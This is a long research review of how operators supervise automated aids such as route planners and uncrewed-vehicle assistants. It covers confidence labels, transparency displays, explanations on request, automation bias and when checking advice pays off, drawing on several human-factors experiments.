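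The labels brought no overall benefit. Students who saw them had a hit rate of .89 and a correct rejection rate of .72, against .88 and .73 for those who did not. Workload, trust and decision times did not differ reliably either. But the students with labels did take notice of them, as their results for each label show:

| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
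| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −.23 | −.53 |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |

When the aid showed high confidence, students accepted more of both its correct and its wrong advice. The small difference in d′, which measures how well they told correct advice from wrong, was not statistically significant. The lower confidence label slowed them by nearly two seconds, as supporters of confidence displays would hope, but the extra time did not make them noticeably more discerning.

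With both displays, the label affected how inclined students were to accept the aid's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected the lower label to work best with the more transparent display, because a student with a reason for doubt could then look for the error in the aid's calculations, but they found no such interaction. The more transparent display also did not protect students from accepting wrong advice that carried the higher label.

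The experiment's design may have limited how much the labels could help. Students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and no other task, so they could check every recommendation and hardly needed help choosing which to check. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that participants in the alarm studies with better results had a second task. Tatasciore's team also assigned the labels at random among the missions with correct recommendations and among those with wrong ones, so "somewhat confident" did not correspond to any visible difficulty, such as patchy weather data. An operator supervising three aircraft has less time to check, and a real automated planner's low confidence would often have a cause that the operator could look up.

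A second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues avoided the last of these problems by linking confidence to difficulty. Fifty-six students steered a ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended turning left or right. When the two turns would leave similar distances between the ships, the recommendation was harder to get right and the aid's stated confidence was lower. Only half of the students saw the confidence figure.

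Showing the figure made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students followed 75% of the recommended turns with the figure and 72% without it. They followed 61% of the wrong recommendations with the figure and 51% without it. A display meant to curb misuse should lower that rate, but with only eight wrong recommendations per student, the difference could easily be chance. Students in both groups followed the aid less often on the harder problems. They may have learned from the feedback after each trial that the aid did worse on close calls, in which case the figure would have given them little new information.

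### What a label is worth over 100 missions

The trial counts in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues show how much an operator could gain from a confidence label. In every 100 missions, the aid was somewhat confident in 50, and its advice was wrong in 20 of them. It was highly confident in the other 50 and wrong in five. The "somewhat confident" label therefore covered half of the missions but four fifths of the errors.

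The table compares ways of using the labels. The rows that include checking assume that a check always reveals whether the advice is right. The last row uses the students' average rates from the previous table.

| Operator's approach | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Reject all "somewhat" advice, accept the rest | 65 | 5 | 30 |
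| Check 50 missions at random, accept the rest | 87 or 88 | 12 or 13 | 0 |
| Check all "somewhat" advice, accept the rest | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| What the students did | 85 | 7 | 8 |

With the label, an operator with time for only 50 checks catches 20 errors instead of 12 or 13. The label doesn't improve accuracy if the operator checks nothing, because even the doubtful advice is right more often than not, so the best policy is still to accept all of it.

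The icing pilots' rule of rejecting all low-confidence advice does badly here, because it avoids 20 bad plans but also rejects 30 good ones. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan were more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one. That could well be true of a diversion that might end in the storm, at least if staying on the present route is safe. The right response to "60% confident" depends on how harmful each mistake would be, which the figure does not measure.

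Five errors remain under the higher label, and an operator who relies on the labels to decide what to check will miss all of them. The students rejected about three of the five, although they were more likely to miss each of these errors than an error under the lower label.

Signal detection theory suggests that the students were, if anything, too suspicious of the highly confident advice. When advice is right nine times in ten, an operator who tells good advice from bad as well as they did, and weighs both kinds of error equally, should set c at about −1.2. The students' average was −.53. At the ideal setting, they would have rejected about two of the five bad plans instead of three, but accepted two or three more of the good ones. So an operator who makes optimal use of an accurate confidence label, by this theory, can still become more prone to misuse when the automation is confidently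 wrong.

The theory also helps explain why the experiment found no overall benefit. At their level of sensitivity, students who used the labels ideally would have made only about two more correct decisions per 100 missions than if they had used the aid ideally without labels. A larger gain would require the labels to make operators better at finding errors, and they did not do so in this experiment.

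### When stated confidence and accuracy part

All of these calculations assume that advice marked "90% confident" is right 90% of the time. Engineers call a system calibrated when this holds for every figure it displays. To be useful, the figures must also differ between good advice and bad. A planner that is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" for every diversion is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the operator choose which diversions to check.

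The experiments above varied a good deal in this respect:

| Experiment | Confidence shown | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | High or low | 89% or 25% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 90% or 60% | 90% or 60% |
| Pharmer and colleagues | 75–80%, 70–74% or 65–69% | 100%, 73% or 59% |

The icing aid had by far the widest gap between its good and bad advice, which may be the main reason it helped. The ship aid also had a fairly wide gap, but its confidence figures did not show it. A student who saw 77% on one problem and 67% on another had little reason to treat them differently, yet the aid was never wrong on the first kind and wrong about two times in five on the second. The null result of Pharmer and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence against confidence displays than it first appears, since figures that matched the aid's accuracy more closely might have helped.

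*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* shows that displaying probabilities helps much more when they are accurate. Participants making in-flight decisions about hazardous weather used a tool that displayed the probability of meeting it along a route. The most accurate version reduced a standard measure of error in their performance by 41% compared with no tool, while a version closer to what today's forecasts can deliver reduced it by only 7%. Even with the best version, participants' judgements were clearly less well calibrated than the tool.

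A route planner's confidence estimate can be badly wrong for the same reason as its advice. The planner that left out the headwind, for example, may show 95% confidence next to its faulty diversion. Tatasciore and colleagues warn about this case, in which the automation has missed information or has no access to it. The high figure then gives the operator a reason not to check the wrong recommendation.

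Systems that learn from examples can also give misleading confidence scores. A neural network that classifies images, such as one that recognises storm cells on radar, usually produces a score for each possible answer, and the scores look like probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that these scores were often too high. Rescaling them using examples that the network had not trained on largely corrected the problem, but this correction relies on future cases resembling those examples. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on deliberately altered data, such as blurred images. Calibration, the match between scores and actual accuracy, got worse with every method as the data became less like the training data. Combining the outputs of several networks limited this decline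 most. Good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on the altered data.

This result is awkward for operators because a low-confidence warning would be most valuable in unusual weather. Suppose the accuracy of "highly confident" advice falls from 90% to 70% in such weather, but the label stays the same. Of every 50 such recommendations that an operator accepts without checking, 15 will now be wrong instead of five.

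People sometimes keep relying on automation even when the display shows that it is performing badly. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had participants look for potholes with a drone that could inspect the road automatically. In bad weather, a reliability indicator showed a large drop in the drone's performance, and the screen and sound effects made the weather change obvious. Participants who had only the indicator kept using the automatic inspection about as much as before, although they would have done better by hand. Other groups also received a prompt when they seemed to be trusting the drone too much. All of these groups told potholes from clear road better in the bad weather than the group without prompts, and the improvement with a verbal prompt was statistically significant.

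## The case for showing less, or showing it only on request

More information on the screen might not have helped the pothole inspectors who kept relying on the drone in bad weather. Some researchers argue that extra information often does harm, because reading takes time and an operator who is reading about one aircraft isn't watching the others. They want displays to show little by default and to give explanations only in training, in quiet periods or when the operator asks.

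### What reading costs

Suppose an operator supervises twelve aircraft and must spend ten seconds reading the display for each one every three minutes. Reading takes 120 of every 180 seconds, which leaves a third of the operator's time for radio calls, route changes and all other work. In general, if each of n aircraft needs t seconds of reading every T seconds, reading takes up nt/T of the operator's time. At the same rate, reading would take a sixth of the operator's time with three aircraft and all of it with eighteen, so a display that works well in a small operation could overwhelm the operator of a large one.

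The average also understates the problem, because explanations can arrive together. If they arrive at random moments, an operator with twelve aircraft would take about ten seconds on average to get to each one, according to queueing theory, compared with one second for an operator with three. A large storm could lead the automation to propose diversions for six aircraft at once, and the operator would then spend 50 seconds reading the first five explanations before starting the last.

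This sum counts all reading as extra work, but an explanation can also save the operator time. An operator who sees an aircraft turn north without explanation may have to work out why from the weather map, the fuel figures and the airspace chart, which could easily take longer than ten seconds. Much of the disagreement about workload is over whether explanations save more time than they take to read. When automation is nearly always right, many operators will not investigate, so an explanation saves them no time.

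### The Army aviators

The most direct aviation evidence for showing less comes from a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 24 rated (qualified) Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing a button when a warning light came on, retuning a radio when they heard their callsign, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keeping two fuel tanks near a set level. Automation could take over any of these tasks and performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better.

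The software estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. It tried to automate a task when the estimate rose above an upper threshold and to hand one back when it fell below a lower threshold. Vogl and colleagues varied the handover method and the display. With forced handover, the automation took and returned tasks without asking. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the aviator decided whether to make it. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with every combination of method and display.

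The "transparent" display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on or off. It also let the aviator adjust some of the automation's settings. The "opaque" display hid this panel and left only the switches. "Transparent" meant that aviators could see why the software rated them as too busy or not busy enough. The panel did not compare two plans or explain a recommendation such as a diversion around a storm.

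Vogl and colleagues expected the panel to reduce workload, because aviators would no longer have to guess what the automation was doing. They concluded that it increased workload (p = .002) and that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005), the two higher levels of situation awareness in Endsley's theory. Trust depended mainly on the handover method (p = .002), and the display had no reliable effect on it. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default in demanding flight, with explanations on demand or in selected phases.

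These conclusions are less secure than they look from the p-values. The tests for workload and situation awareness each combined ten measures, so a low p-value shows that the two displays differed, but only the individual measures can show which was better. The table below averages the results over both handover methods, with performance scored so that higher is better.

| | Opaque display | Transparent display |
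|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | .63 | .80 |
| Warning-light score (0 to 100) | 65 | 67 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | .78 | .70 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | .29 | .63 |

The aviators did not report a higher workload with the panel. The finding of higher workload rests on multitasking efficiency and the warning-light task, the only two workload measures that individually differed reliably. Vogl and colleagues write that both were worse with the transparent display, but the published averages show both as better. The averages also show much better projection with the transparent display. Either the averages or the written account must be wrong, perhaps because a sign changed when the researchers reversed some scores so that higher values meant more workload. Until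 they resolve this, comprehension is the only one of these measures that was clearly better with the opaque display.

Trust questionnaires hardly differed between handover conditions. The clearest difference was that aviators watched the fuel task about twice as much while the automation was running it if the handover had been forced. Vogl and colleagues treat less watching as a sign of greater trust, but the automation performed like a novice, so keeping an eye on it may have been sensible.

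The task also differs considerably from supervising aircraft. The aviators had their hands on the controls, and a warning light went out after five seconds if they missed it, so even a glance at the panel could lose them points. An operator with three cargo aircraft mostly watches software fly and occasionally makes a decision about a route. The situation awareness questions were also specific to the simulator; one projection question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Because the automation did not propose plans that could turn out to be wrong, the study cannot show whether the panel would have helped anyone catch a bad diversion.

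Supervision can become this busy for short periods, such as when two aircraft need new routes while a controller is calling about the third. The study's recommendation is most plausible for those periods, and for information, like the workload panel, that does not help the operator with the current decision.

### When one more detail undid the benefit

The convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues tested explanations that were relevant to the decision, and their participants were also busy. In the first experiment, 60 people supervised three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats, answering questions about the situation and reading messages from a commander, which arrived about every 30 seconds. Over three missions, a software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones if they had followed the commander's messages, which might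 report that a hazard had cleared.

One group of 20 saw only the agent's suggestions, another also saw the reason for each, and a third saw both the reason and the age of the information behind it.

| Text from the agent | Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | .46 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | .81 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | .56 |

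Showing participants a short reason reduced misuse by about two thirds, even though they had several other tasks, and did not reliably slow their decisions on the wrong suggestions. Of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion, six were in the group that saw no reasons. These results are strong evidence against removing all explanations from a busy operator's screen.

Adding the age of the information undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues had predicted such a reversal because they expected too much information to overload people and make them complacent, meaning ready to accept the agent's suggestions without enough thought. But overload is an odd explanation for the effect of "1 hour", which takes almost no time to read. The ambiguity that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues noted seems at least as likely a cause, since the reader has to guess whether the hazard is still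 there. The formula nt/T includes only reading time, so it omits the effort of answering a difficult question raised by a short item.

In the second experiment, the map also marked possible hazards on the alternative route. Showing reasons then had little effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the age of the information still seemed to encourage complacency, as participants performed worse and decided faster. An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something the operator cannot already see. If the map shows a storm across the planned route, adding text to explain that the aircraft is turning to avoid it gives the operator more to read but little new information.

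### Talkative drones and additional agents

Spoken explanations can be harder to manage, because the operator cannot skim them or put them off. For *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) built a fishing game to imitate the work of the officer who coordinates the crew of a US Navy patrol aircraft. Each of the 45 participants worked with five drones. Three reported on the fish they detected, and the other two carried out spoken commands, such as baiting hooks and dropping nets.

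The researchers divided the participants among three levels of transparency. When a drone could not drop its line, it announced "Error" at the lowest level, "Error, Deployment" at the middle level and "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait" at the highest. The lower levels also left out other details, such as which drone the message came from.

Participants at the highest transparency level reported a significantly higher workload than those at the lowest (p = .014), mainly because they found the task more mentally demanding and more rushed. They did not catch significantly more of the right fish or show better situation awareness. Bond and colleagues think the long announcements overwhelmed participants, who had to keep listening and wait for a gap before giving a command. The researchers suggest using a low level of transparency for the Navy's system or letting the user choose the level.

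The fuller announcements may have had some value. Participants at the highest level caught no wrong fish, and they used less bait and other fishing equipment than those at the lowest level. Bond and colleagues thought the game might have been too hard, as hardly anyone caught all the fish in a round. With only about 15 people at each level, a modest improvement might not have shown up. The results are better evidence against long speech on a busy voice channel than against telling an operator why a command failed. An operator who talks to air traffic control would have the same difficulty with spoken explanations from aircraft.

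Adding agents increases the competition for attention, even when it adds no work. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students worked with an assistant that assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions and a system that kept ships on course. They completed the same number of tasks whether they monitored one agent at a time or two together. Monitoring two raised their average workload rating from 39.8 to 48.3 out of 100 and lowered their ratings of their own situation awareness from 25.0 to 16.6.

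Those ratings were lower still when the two systems were of different kinds. A mixed fleet could therefore be harder to supervise than a uniform fleet of the same size, because the operator has to remember how each type of automation works. The experiment was very small and went no further than two systems. But it does show why an estimate based only on reading time is likely to be too low for twelve aircraft, since such an estimate leaves out the added difficulty of dividing attention.

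### Displays that save work

More transparent displays did not increase workload in other experiments on uncrewed vehicles, including the first IMPACT experiment. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore's team, students rated their workload slightly lower with the more transparent display. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled its results with those of earlier experiments on the same vehicle-selection task and found that more transparent displays were associated with faster decisions and lower workload.

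Xu and colleagues found a larger benefit in a second experiment, with 22 students and the same two kinds of system. Adding the systems' reasoning to the display lowered the average workload rating from about 42 to 36, raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%, and increased the students' ratings of their own situation awareness. The plainer version of the vehicle assistant showed only which vehicle it recommended, while the fuller version also showed how it had calculated the scores. Students had the formulas in both versions, but with the plainer one they had to do the arithmetic themselves to check the recommendation. The ship system's plainer version flagged abnormal values, and its fuller version also analysed them to help with the diagnosis.

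In both cases, the added information did part of the student's job, which probably explains why workload fell. By contrast, the Army panel's workload estimate does not help anyone retune a radio or balance a fuel tank. In the storm diversion, a line giving the fuel remaining on arrival saves the operator a calculation, but a graph of how often the route planner has updated its forecast only adds something to look at.

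Graphics may also make a display easier to read. In the vehicle-selection task, the fuller display used three bar graphs, for travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A shorter bar meant a better score, and a green border marked the vehicle that the aid rated higher. If the aid had taken rain into account, a rain symbol appeared above the bar with the amount rain had added or subtracted. A student could compare the vehicles at a glance and look for a missing symbol, without reading a paragraph about each one.

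This explanation is plausible, and earlier work on displaying uncertainty supports it, but these experiments did not present the same information in both words and pictures. They also differed in many other ways, including the number of other tasks and the time allowed for each decision. The convoy results show that text can also work well if it is short and unambiguous. A message's length and its relevance to the decision may matter more than whether it uses words or pictures.

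The good workload results also come mostly from people who had little else to do. Students in the vehicle-selection task usually had 20 to 30 seconds for each mission, and no second aircraft needed their attention. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier studies that added a second task or tighter time limits, greater transparency did not offset the resulting loss of accuracy. An operator therefore cannot count on a fuller explanation to make up for having too little time to read it, though this doesn't mean that the displays made busy people perform worse.

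### Letting the operator choose

If explanations are useful on some occasions and a nuisance on others, the obvious compromise is to let the operator open them when needed, which Tatasciore and colleagues call adaptable transparency. They expected it to improve decisions, because an operator who asks for an explanation should be more likely to read it carefully than one who finds it already on the screen. They also expected it to raise workload, because deciding when to ask takes some effort.

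Two experiments tested this idea by having students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 80% of the time. The students had the plainer display on 50 missions and the fuller one, with bar graphs, on another 50. On the remaining 50, they could choose which display to use.

In the first experiment, the students had six seconds to look over each mission before the aid's advice appeared. They rated how difficult the mission looked and then, when they had a choice, picked a display. The second experiment had no preview. Students began with the plainer display and could open the fuller one at any time with a click.

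| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 | 12 |

The students did without the fuller display on most missions, even though it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. They used it more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the missions on which they used it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for those on which they kept the plainer display. In the second experiment, 63% of those who used the fuller display at least once said they had based the choice on difficulty.

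Students did not reliably ask for the fuller display more often when a mistake would cost them more. In the first experiment, a wrong choice on a mission marked as high risk took more from their cash bonus, but they asked for the fuller display on 40% of those missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The risk may not have felt real, since the maximum bonus was only 30 Australian dollars. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this explanation because, in an earlier experiment with the same kind of payments, people checked advice more and rejected more of the wrong advice when the stakes were higher.

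Having the choice did not make students better at telling correct advice from wrong advice in either experiment. They accepted more correct advice than with the plainer display, but no more than when the fuller display was always shown, and they did not reject more of the wrong advice. Students in the first experiment reported a higher workload when they had to choose. Students in the second, who rated their workload after every mission, did not, so it is uncertain whether choosing adds to workload.

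The fuller display did not reliably improve overall d′ in these two experiments, although it had in earlier ones. Letting students choose when to open it therefore had little benefit to build on, especially in the first experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues also could not tell whether the fuller display helped on the missions where students opened it, because these were the missions they found harder and where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway.

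An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation with multiple vehicles to compare explanations on request with explanations that people had to step through in a fixed order. People who could ask for what they wanted trusted the system more and performed as well or at times better. Tatasciore and colleagues, who review this experiment, add that these participants decided faster and chose the fuller information on 68% of trials.

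These results are compatible with the Australian ones because the two studies compared on-request explanations with different alternatives. Vered and colleagues showed that choosing what to read is better than having to go through all of it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether choosing is better than having everything in view, where a person can ignore whatever is not useful. The gap between 68% and about 41% is harder to explain, since the tasks and displays also differed. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that their students may have asked too rarely, but hesitate to conclude it.

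A display that reduced reading without reducing accuracy would help an operator with many aircraft, and the Australian results are consistent with this. The students skipped the fuller display on more than half of the missions and did not do detectably worse than when it was always shown. If the operator with twelve aircraft opened 41% of the ten-second explanations, reading would take about 27% of the available time instead of 67%. Even if deciding whether to open each one took two seconds, the total would be about 41%. But the experiments did not test whether operators would benefit from the time saved, because the students had no other task to do.

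The main weakness of explanations on request is that operators must know when they need one. Students judged this by how hard the mission looked, which is not the same as how likely the aid was to be wrong. If the route planner leaves out the headwind on a short diversion in clear air, the decision looks easy, and the operator has no reason to open the explanation that might reveal the omission. An operator who already trusts the planner too much is also the least likely to ask. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never asked for an explanation, although they knew the aid could make mistakes.

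Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that future systems could display an estimate of each mission's difficulty to help people decide when to ask. Another option is to keep one short reason on the screen and put the calculations behind a click. The convoy results suggest that a single reason can prevent a good deal of misuse. If each reason took three seconds to read, reading them for twelve aircraft would take only a fifth of the operator's time. The designer would still have to choose the right reason to show. "Southern route crosses closed airspace" is true and quick to read, but it would not alert the operator to the missing headwind on the northern route.

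## The case for changing the task as well as the display

Operators may not read even a well-chosen explanation. Some researchers expect this to happen often with reliable automation, because people have limited attention and give little of it to things that almost never go wrong. On this view, overtrust comes largely from the job itself. An operator may have several aircraft to watch and a route planner that has been right all week, so the task may need to change along with the display to give the operator a reason to look at it.

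### How people decide where to look

The theory began with experiments in which John Senders, a pioneer of research on visual attention, had people watch several dials with randomly moving pointers and press a button whenever a pointer passed a limit. Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering, which states that an observer must sample a signal at least twice as often as its highest frequency to lose no information. *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) gives the example of a pointer with a highest frequency of 0.48 cycles per second, which needs about 0.96 looks per second. If each look lasts 0.3 seconds, that dial takes up 29% of the observer's time. If the shares for all the dials add up to more than 100%, the observer can't keep up with them.

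People came close to this ideal. In one experiment by Senders, five participants looked at each dial about 2.4 times per cycle of its highest frequency, and the correlation between a dial's speed and how often they looked at it was .98. The sample was small, but Senders recorded the participants over many sessions, and a replication with modern eye-tracking equipment confirmed the findings.

Looking at a planner that is nearly always right, like looking at a slow-moving dial, rarely tells the operator anything new. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, noted that people eventually tend to ignore repeated messages, which suggested that uncertainty partly controls attention. An operator may therefore only glance at the hundredth "Diverting north to avoid storm" message, even if the line below it mentions missing wind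 data.

How soon people look again also depends on what they saw last time. In Senders's example, someone is reading beside a swimming pool while an infant crawls on the grass. The reader looks up sooner if the infant was near the edge at the last glance or heading towards it. An operator might likewise return sooner to an aircraft that is low on fuel. But this works only if the last look revealed the danger. The planner that left out the headwind shows plenty of fuel, so the operator would see no reason to return sooner.

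Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of theory to defend operators against the charge of complacency. In a 2000 paper quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Even an ideal observer with several things to watch will miss some signals. Suppose an operator glances at random among several aircraft, each glance lasts ten seconds, and one glance in fifteen goes to a particular aircraft. If a warning about that aircraft stays on the screen for a minute, the operator will miss it about two times in three. An operator who looked at that aircraft more often would miss more elsewhere.

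Unlike Senders's dials, an operator's aircraft are not all equally important. Christopher Wickens's SEEV model allows for this by predicting attention from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* explains that salience is how strongly something attracts the eye, and effort is the exertion needed to look at it. Expectancy depends on how often the information changes, and value on how much it matters to the task. Wickens and Sebok report that the model predicted how pilots spread their attention across an automated Boeing 747 cockpit with a correlation of 0.85.

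A designer can increase the salience of an explanation by making it brighter, and reduce the effort of checking it by putting it beside the button that accepts the diversion. Neither change gives the operator more reason to expect an error, and greater salience can also do harm. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled flight-simulator studies in which pilots faced unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots with a head-up display, which puts flight information in their forward view, missed 36% of the events outside the aircraft, compared with 27% for pilots without one. The pooled studies differed in other ways too, but a vivid explanation of one aircraft's diversion could plausibly draw attention away from another aircraft in the same way.

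### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brought together research on complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring automation too little. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. An operator who does nothing because the planner failed to detect a storm makes an error of omission, while one who accepts a bad diversion proposed by the planner makes an error of commission, or misuse.

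Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automation for attention. They concluded that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In their account, attention is central to both. Whenever unchecked advice turns out well, the operator has less reason to check the next recommendation. People can also look at the evidence against a recommendation without taking it in, so opening an explanation does not guarantee they will use it.

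Competition for attention can't be the whole cause of misuse, though. The students in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore's team had no other task, yet still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Some may have seen little point in checking, but others probably checked and missed the error. Changing the task is more likely to help with the first problem, and improving the display with the second.

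### When a check is worth making

The argument can be put as a formula. Checking a recommendation pays when

p × D × L > k

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, D is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss that the operator avoids by catching it, and k is what the operator gives up by checking, including anything they could have done for the other aircraft in that time. So k is small on a quiet night and large while an air traffic controller is waiting for an answer.

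Suppose accepting a bad diversion wastes $500 (L) in fuel and late deliveries. With a plain display, a check is slow, costs $12 (k) and finds 30% of errors (D = 0.3). A good transparency display raises D to 0.8 and lowers k to $4. The table shows the average saving from a check, p × D × L, for several values of p and for a much larger loss.

| Chance that advice is wrong (p) | Loss avoided (L) | Saving with plain display (check costs $12) | Saving with good display (check costs $4) |
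|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $500 | $37.50 | $100 |
| 5% | $500 | $7.50 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.15 | $0.40 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $15 | $40 |

When the advice is wrong one time in four, checking it is worthwhile with either display. When it is wrong one time in twenty, checking is worthwhile only with the good display, which makes a strong case for transparency. When it is wrong one time in a thousand, reading even the good display costs ten times as much as it saves, so it is sensible for an operator facing a $500 risk to skip the explanation.

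The last row shows that checking is worthwhile even when the planner is right 999 times in a thousand, if a bad diversion could destroy a $50,000 aircraft. With the good display, checking is worthwhile for any loss above $5,000, compared with $40,000 for the plain display. The display therefore still matters when automation is very reliable, but mainly for decisions with serious consequences.

The formula omits the cost of checks that lead the operator to reject good advice. If this happens in 2% of checks on correct advice and costs $100 each time, it adds about $2 to the average cost of a check. That is small compared with a possible saving of $40, but five times the saving of $0.40 in the third row. As automation improves, a larger share of the rejections that result from checking will be mistakes, unless operators also get better at telling good advice from bad.

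A check is also useless if it cannot reveal the error. If a wind reading is wrong and the planner has not flagged it, D is close to zero for anyone who looks only at the planner's display.

### What operators believe, and who pays

The strongest objection to this argument is that operators act on the values they perceive, which may be far from the true ones. If the planner is wrong once in a thousand decisions, about 61% of operators will see no errors in their first 500. An operator who concludes that the planner never fails has set p to zero, so no loss is large enough to justify a check. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors and overtrust the system.

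A railway incident shows how quickly this can happen. In 2015, British track workers narrowly escaped an accident near Doncaster while walking back along a line that was open to trains. According to Aerossurance, they had made the same walk safely earlier that day and assumed it would be fine again. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance describes, prefers to discuss such cases in terms of risk perception and risk tolerance. Some people do not see the risk, while others see it and decide to accept it. Evidence of past failures might help the first group, but the second group needs a reason to care more about the outcome.

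Operators may also not bear the loss. The company pays for a lost aircraft, and people on the ground may be hurt in a crash, while the operator does all the work of checking. If the company also judges operators by how many aircraft they handle, a careful check may leave them worse off. An operator can then be acting reasonably in their own interest and still be checking less than everyone else would want.

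Holding people accountable for their decisions can narrow this gap. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits an earlier finding, mentioned by Tatasciore and colleagues, that people checked advice more when mistakes cost them more money. It also suggests that a company could reduce misuse partly by changing what it rewards, without altering the display.

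### Removing the recommendation

A more drastic change is to give operators the automation's analysis but no recommendation, so that they have to use the analysis to decide. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students on the vehicle-selection task. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group got no extra information from the aid, a second saw bar graphs of its scores, and a third also saw how it had calculated each score.

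The aid recommended the correct vehicle on 82.5% of missions. On some of those missions, it still made small calculation errors that did not affect the choice, so students could not reject a recommendation just because they spotted a mistake. After choosing a vehicle, students with the extra information had three seconds to say whether that information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues used the students' answers as an indirect measure of how closely they had examined the information.

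| | With recommendation | Without recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct vehicle chosen | 89% | 85% |
| Accuracy of information judged correctly | 93% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision (seconds) | 16.1 | 17.4 |

Students scrutinised the information slightly better without a recommendation, as the attention theories predict. But the gain was only about one more correct judgement per 100 missions, and they chose the wrong vehicle about four more times. They were also slower and rated the system as less usable. Workload and trust ratings did not differ reliably.

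The extra information significantly improved students' choices only when they had a recommendation, although Gegoff and colleagues had expected it to help most when students had none. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a direct test of whether the benefit depended on the recommendation was not significant (p = .28). The experiment still shows that removing recommendations is unlikely to improve performance on this task by making people think harder.

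The 89% and 85% figures cover all missions, so they do not show whether students were less likely to be misled when the aid was wrong. Removing the recommendation would not fully protect students, because the graphs contained the same faulty calculation.

This remedy also becomes less attractive as automation improves. Students who accepted every recommendation would have been right 82.5% of the time, slightly less often than those who decided without one. If the aid had been right 99% of the time and students without its advice had stayed at 85%, withholding the advice would have caused 14 extra mistakes per 100 missions. They would probably have done somewhat better than 85%, because a more reliable aid would also supply better information, but the gap would be hard to close. (Gegoff's team varied reliability directly in an earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the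 Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*.)

### Telling people to check, or making them judge first

A gentler approach is to keep the recommendation and remind people to check it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another University of Western Australia study of uncrewed vehicle missions, compared students' decisions with and without "trust calibration feedback", a message that told them to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate. The feedback did not make their use of the aid more accurate or increase the benefit of a more transparent display. The more transparent display improved accuracy and decision time by itself, and lowered workload.

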